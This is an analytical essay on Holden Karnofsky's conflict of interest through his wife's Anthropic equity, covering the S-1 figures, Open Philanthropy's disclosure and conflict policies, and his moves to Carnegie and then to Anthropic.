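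She does not seem to have given away much of the pledged stake yet, since the seven co-founders each hold between about 232 million and 244 million shares, and her holding is in the middle of that range. The filing lists 4.6 million shares under her brother Dario's name that he no longer owns because he has given them to donor-advised funds, a type of charitable account. The comparison would not reveal earlier gifts or sales if all seven had given away or sold similar amounts.

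The stake was large enough to matter by Sol3:2's test. It was worth well over ten billion dollars at the private price and nearly thirty billion at the higher one. The pledge would bring what the family keeps much closer to the billion or two that Sol3:2 thought harmless, but that reduces the conflict only if money meant for charity creates no bias. Karnofsky had spent his career directing donations, so he had more reason than most people to care about money his family intended to give away.

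Daniela Amodei would also keep her say in running Anthropic if she gave the shares away. Under the structure in the S-1, a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. That share has no economic value, and her part in controlling it does not depend on how much ordinary stock she keeps. Even if she honoured the pledge in full, Karnofsky would still be married to the chair of Anthropic's board, who is also one of the seven people who control that vote.

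### His own stake

Karnofsky has had equity of his own only since joining Anthropic in January 2025. The part of it that the S-1 counts is worth at most the $15.6 million shown in the table, but his full award could be worth more or less than that.

Karnofsky's stake could be worth less because he has to pay the exercise price on any options. If all 264,500 shares were options with a hypothetical exercise price of $20, they would be worth about $10.3 million. Lichtenberg reports no exercise price for Karnofsky and notes that the ownership table does not give the co-founders' exercise prices.

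It could be worth more because the count excludes any equity Karnofsky was due to receive more than 60 days after 30 September, or after the end of November 2026. Companies usually release employees' equity gradually over several years. The S-1's section on related-person transactions may contain more about his pay. US rules generally require a company to describe dealings worth over $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative of either has a material interest, and these can include a job for the president's husband.

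His wife's stake is far larger than his award, whatever the award's full size. The counted part of his award is about 0.1% of her entry, and a full award ten times that size would still be only about 1%.

The October S-1 was preliminary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected the next amendment to include an offering price and third-quarter results. Each $10 increase in the share price adds about $2.4 billion to Daniela Amodei's entry and $2.6 million to her husband's part of it. The offering could also reduce her shareholding, because Anthropic named all seven co-founders as sellers and left blank how many shares each would sell.

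The table also leaves out her OpenAI equity, which Anthropic had no reason to list in its filing. Karnofsky has never said how large it is, and in 2023 she had not pledged any of it.

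## Written rules and changes of role: how the conflict was handled

While Karnofsky was telling readers and people he met about the conflict, Open Philanthropy published very little about how it was handling the matter, partly as a matter of policy. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, it generally stopped putting relationship disclosures on its grant pages and removed most of the old ones.

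### The 2017 disclosure policy

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says the organisation removed old disclosures because it had changed its mind about what was important to publish and thought some of them intruded needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. It left a few up because they had already been discussed publicly elsewhere, or because readers needed them to understand the basic case for a grant. Either exception could explain why the disclosures on the OpenAI page stayed up.

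Grant investigators, the staff who research possible grants, still had to disclose relevant relationships internally, and the people approving the grant had to take them into account. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out every grantee its staff knew. It hired people with strong connections in their fields, and thought such a rule would make it miss some of its best opportunities.

The privacy argument is reasonable for a junior employee dating someone at a small charity, but it does not apply well to Karnofsky, an executive who had written about his wife's job and equity on his blog. Open Philanthropy also reserved the right to publish a disclosure when it thought doing so would help other donors learn from its work, so it could have mentioned his tie to Anthropic on any grant page where it was relevant.

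Another weakness is that the 2017 policy has investigators tell decision-makers about their own ties but gives no instructions for a decision-maker who has a tie himself. Karnofsky was one of Open Philanthropy's two grant approvers in 2018.

### The conflict-of-interest policy, step by step

Open Philanthropy later published a summary of a fuller policy on conflicts of interest. The summary is undated, but by April 2024 the disclosure policy linked to a page on conflicts of interest, presumably this one or an earlier version. It is unknown whether the same procedure applied in 2021, when Anthropic began.

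The procedure for grants works as follows:

1. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with their grants. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially.
2. The investigator updates the list at least once a year.
3. The legal team reviews it, consulting the organisation's leadership and sometimes the investigator, and draws up a list of "material conflicts" with the steps each one requires.
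4. At the start of an investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and those steps.

The mildest remedy is to tell the other approvers about the conflict. A more serious conflict may call for an independent reviewer to evaluate the grant, and the strongest remedy is for the investigator to recuse themselves from the investigation. The choice depends on how serious the conflict is, whether a suitable replacement is available, and the risk of actual or apparent bias.

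The policy applies to all "team members", which on paper includes executives. Its examples of a conflict include supervising somebody who is investigating a grant to a friend or partner, and having a spouse who is an executive at a grantee. The second example does not quite fit Karnofsky, because Open Philanthropy is not known to have made a grant to Anthropic. His conflict concerned grants to other groups whose research or policy work could help or hurt the company.

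But the procedure is written for an ordinary employee who has a manager. If a co-chief executive has the conflict, the legal team has to set conditions for its own boss after consulting a leadership that includes him. The board could step in, but the summary doesn't cover how directors should handle an executive's conflict or their own.

Staff also may not trade in companies on a restricted list or trade on confidential information. These rules limit only buying and selling, so they would not have required divestment even if Anthropic was on the list and the rules covered spouses.

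The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, has the legal team "recommend" measures rather than prepare a list of required steps, as the earlier version did, though it still mentions "steps required" further down. It also discourages staff from joining non-profit boards, especially those of grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can clash with their job. Coefficient Giving suggests that they attend as observers or just give detailed feedback. The policy would probably have discouraged Karnofsky's 2017 arrangement with OpenAI, although it still allows board service under certain conditions.

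### Looking for a recusal

No Open Philanthropy grant page from 2021 onwards is known to mention Karnofsky's interest in Anthropic or record a recusal. This is based on a sample that includes grants to some well-known AI safety groups. Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* puts Open Philanthropy's total at more than 2,600 grants, so there could be an exception.

We can infer almost nothing from the absence of recusals in the sampled pages, because the pages contain so little detail that they would look the same whether Karnofsky had recused himself from all of the grants or none of them. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $9.42 million for Redwood Research, a non-profit working on alignment, and named Nick Beckstead as the investigator but did not name who approved the grant. It explained another $10.7 million for Redwood in 2022 in three sentences, and was just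 as brief about a further $5.3 million in 2023. *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* shows that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in depth about most grants by September 2016.

Any recusal by Karnofsky from grants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have been worth knowing about. Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 for ARC in March 2022, describing its aim as alignment strategies that industry could adopt, and a further $1.25 million over two years that November. Three months later, Karnofsky wrote that he wanted to help ARC and others work out safety standards that major AI companies would be likely to sign. So while he was co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy was funding a group that would soon be helping to write standards for companies like his wife's. This shows that a grant could matter to Anthropic even if Anthropic received none of the money. It doesn't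 suggest that ARC went easy on Anthropic, and general support for a safety group is an ordinary grant for Open Philanthropy.

ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy* flags "conflict of interest transactions" for 2021 and 2022 in the tax returns of the organisation's research non-profit. These may be a false lead, since the page does not describe them and nothing connects them to Anthropic.

It is also unclear who should have made the decision if Karnofsky had stepped aside. The other approver in 2018 was Tuna, whose husband had since invested in Anthropic. Alexander Berger, who became co-chief executive in mid-2021, would have been a better choice, assuming he had no stake of his own.

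### Leaving Open Philanthropy in stages

Karnofsky gave up his power over grants gradually, and at first he did not cite the conflict as a reason. Since 2018, well before Anthropic existed, he, Berger, Moskovitz and Tuna had been discussing how Open Philanthropy could run without him. Berger's promotion in 2021 was part of that plan. It put Berger in charge of global health and wellbeing, which had more than half of the staff and the giving. Karnofsky therefore presumably kept control of the AI grants, though his wife had just co-founded an AI company.

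Karnofsky's leave began on 8 March 2023, with Berger in sole charge. He said he was taking it because transformative AI might be close and because he preferred helping to build several organisations to running one indefinitely. On 27 July, in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) announced that the change was permanent and that he would stay on as Director of AI Strategy. He had thought about joining or starting another organisation but considered Open Philanthropy the best place for his AI work for now. The announcement did not mention the conflict.

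Many outsiders would reasonably assume that his new job, Director of AI Strategy at a major funder of AI safety, gave him a say in who got the money. Nine months later, on 29 April 2024, Karnofsky (2024) said in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving the funder because he no longer did much grantmaking and confusion about this was a significant problem. He wanted "less ambiguity about my role in its funding decisions", and his marriage to the president of a major AI company made this more pressing. He also wanted to get away from the power philanthropists have over other people.

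This is his clearest statement that the conflict affected which job he held. Berger (2024) announced the departure the same day in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, listing many of Karnofsky's achievements but not mentioning the conflict.

If Karnofsky's account is right, his 2024 departure mostly fixed the appearance of a conflict, because he had already given up most of his influence over grants. The conflict was more serious in the little over two years between Anthropic's start and his leave, when he was helping to run Open Philanthropy and probably overseeing its AI grants. Outsiders know least about how Open Philanthropy handled the conflict in that period.

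### The seat he kept

Karnofsky cut only some of his ties in April 2024 and said he would remain on Open Philanthropy's board of directors "at least for the time being".

Open Philanthropy was a group of related organisations with separate boards. An old copy of Open Philanthropy's *Who We Are* lists Karnofsky on the boards of the research non-profit and the company that employed the staff who investigated and recommended grants. He was also a director of the group's social welfare organisation, which spent $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. He didn't specify which of these seats he was keeping.

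It is unclear when he gave up these board seats. The 2024 tax returns for the research non-profit and the Action Fund both list him as a director, but this shows only that he served for part of the year, and his announcement shows that he was on a board in April. By May 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* did not list him on either board, and Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, which lists the boards as of 2026, does not list him either. His service on the two boards therefore ended between 29 April 2024 and May 2025. He may have left when he joined Anthropic in January 2025, the natural time to do so, but he may also have been both an Anthropic employee and a director of the funder for a few months.

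A director helps supervise the chief executive, who is responsible for grants, even if the director does not usually pick individual ones. By keeping his board seat, Karnofsky therefore left some of the ambiguity he had said he wanted to end.

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years for research on international AI governance at Carnegie, Karnofsky's new employer, according to the grant record copied by Longterm Wiki. Matt Sheehan led the research. In announcing his move, Karnofsky named Sheehan's work on China as one of Carnegie's attractions but did not mention the grant, which was due to end about a month before he arrived. This connection was minor compared with the tie to Anthropic, but readers of the announcement might have wanted to know about it.

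The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace handled the main conflict well. It disclosed in its biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Anyone who looked up the author of a Carnegie paper could find this next to his credentials.

### Adam Scholl's question about the stake

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Karnofsky also posted the news, user Adam Scholl replied within hours that the move made sense for Open Philanthropy but made the conflict more alarming in another way, because Karnofsky would now be trying to influence national policy. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as trying to turn the equity into cash.

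The top ten was probably an exaggeration, given how much the largest shareholders of the big technology companies had at stake in AI. The question was still a good one, because a pause was the sort of policy a Carnegie scholar might be asked to judge.

Karnofsky answered two weeks later that his wife was not currently planning to divest "the full amount of her equity". He gave three reasons.

One reason was that the shares belonged to his wife, so the decision to sell was hers. That explains why he could not promise a sale, but the money would affect the household in much the same way whichever spouse owned the shares. For this reason, US law generally bars federal officials from taking part in matters that affect a spouse's financial interests. Karnofsky was not a federal official, but he could still choose which questions to work on.

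He also said that the equity carried important votes, so selling or donating all of it could affect how Anthropic was governed. This is a serious concern for someone who thinks it matters who controls an AI company, but keeping the pledge to give away 80% of her Anthropic equity would raise the same problem. His objection also doesn't rule out selling part of the stake, and Scholl had not asked for a complete sale. By October 2026 the objection was much weaker, because the co-founders' special share did not depend on their ordinary stock.

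There was a practical obstacle that Karnofsky did not mention. Anthropic was private in 2024, so she could not simply have sold her shares on an exchange. In February 2026 the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

His last reason was that divestment would make little difference, since he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, with or without equity. This is the strongest of the three reasons, but it does not show that a sale would have made little difference. A sale would not have made him impartial, but it could have made him less biased, and Scholl was asking about a particular financial loss, which a sale would have removed or reduced. Karnofsky would also have found it easier to argue for a policy that hurt Anthropic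 if his family stood to lose only some of his wife's professional success and not a fortune as well. If selling really could not have reduced the conflict, that would be a reason for him to keep further away from questions about Anthropic rather than only disclose the conflict.

Karnofsky decided to keep trying to reduce AI risk despite what he called "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away." He wrote that at Carnegie he would have no authority over grants, only his own time and his ability to make arguments, and that people would have to decide for themselves how to weigh the conflict.

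He added that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that he persistently tried to tell the people he dealt with about this. He believed nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the equity, but he did not expect everyone to be reassured.

The statement about a pause has some value as evidence, because it goes against his family's financial interest and an investor protecting a stake would have little reason to keep repeating it. But the condition "if it were all up to me" would never be met, so the statement committed him to little. He worked instead on a framework in which companies watch for early signs of dangerous capabilities and pause only if their protections are not ready in time. Greg Colbourn, another forum user, quoted the statement back to him and urged him to push for a pause in the new job. Karnofsky might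 well have favoured the narrower framework even without any equity, since he thought it could win support outside the existing AI safety community, but it was also far easier for an AI company to accept.

### Joining Anthropic

In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic as a member of its technical staff. Anthropic did not announce the hire, and Mathews and Goldman reported it in February after he updated his LinkedIn profile. A company spokesperson told them that he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties Anthropic's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. He was still working on the policy in 2026, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, his affiliate biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

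Once Karnofsky joined Anthropic, readers no longer had to work out whether an apparently independent expert had a stake in the company, because nobody expects an employee to be neutral about his employer. But the job created a more ordinary problem inside Anthropic, since he now worked under leaders who included his wife. He reports to Kaplan rather than to her, but this does little to reduce any reluctance colleagues may feel to criticise the president's husband. His Berkman Klein biography names his employer but omits the marriage and the equity, both of which his Carnegie biography included.

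The Responsible Scaling Policy also matters more to Anthropic's finances than most employees' work, because strict safeguards can be expensive and delay a product. Transformer, which disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that Karnofsky led the development of the version announced on 24 February 2026. The new version recommends that major AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and it requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

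Karnofsky himself saw a difficulty with this, writing that many Anthropic employees were socially close to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviewing. His own household's pledged shares could create the same problem, depending on where the money goes. Some reviewers have already taken precautions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions.

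### What each remedy removes

Disclosure informs people of a conflict but does not remove it. That can be enough when the audience is free to disagree, as readers of a Carnegie paper are. It is much less useful for grants, because an applicant who learns that the approver is married to the president of a rival funder or company can hardly ask for a different approver. Open Philanthropy's public grant pages did not include even that information.

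Recusal removes a person's influence over a particular decision. It would have worked for a grant with an obvious link to Anthropic, but many AI grants have some bearing on AI companies, and staying out of all of them would have left Karnofsky with little of his AI portfolio to run. A recused executive also still sets budgets and hires the people who decide in his place. An independent reviewer is a sensible compromise for borderline cases, provided the reviewer does not report to him.

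Divestment would have removed the family's financial stake in Anthropic but not the conflict created by Karnofsky's marriage. It is the only major remedy the family is not known to have used on a large scale. It would have helped most during his time at Carnegie, when he had little formal power to give up and the main concern was how much money a pause would cost him.

Leaving a post is the most complete remedy for the organisation left behind, because the person can no longer act on a bias there, whatever its source. Karnofsky left both OpenAI's board and Open Philanthropy, and he said the conflict was part of his reason for leaving the latter. But that departure came more than three years after Anthropic was founded, and he kept a board seat for a time. He also still had the conflict when he moved to Carnegie, where the remedy had to start again with disclosure.
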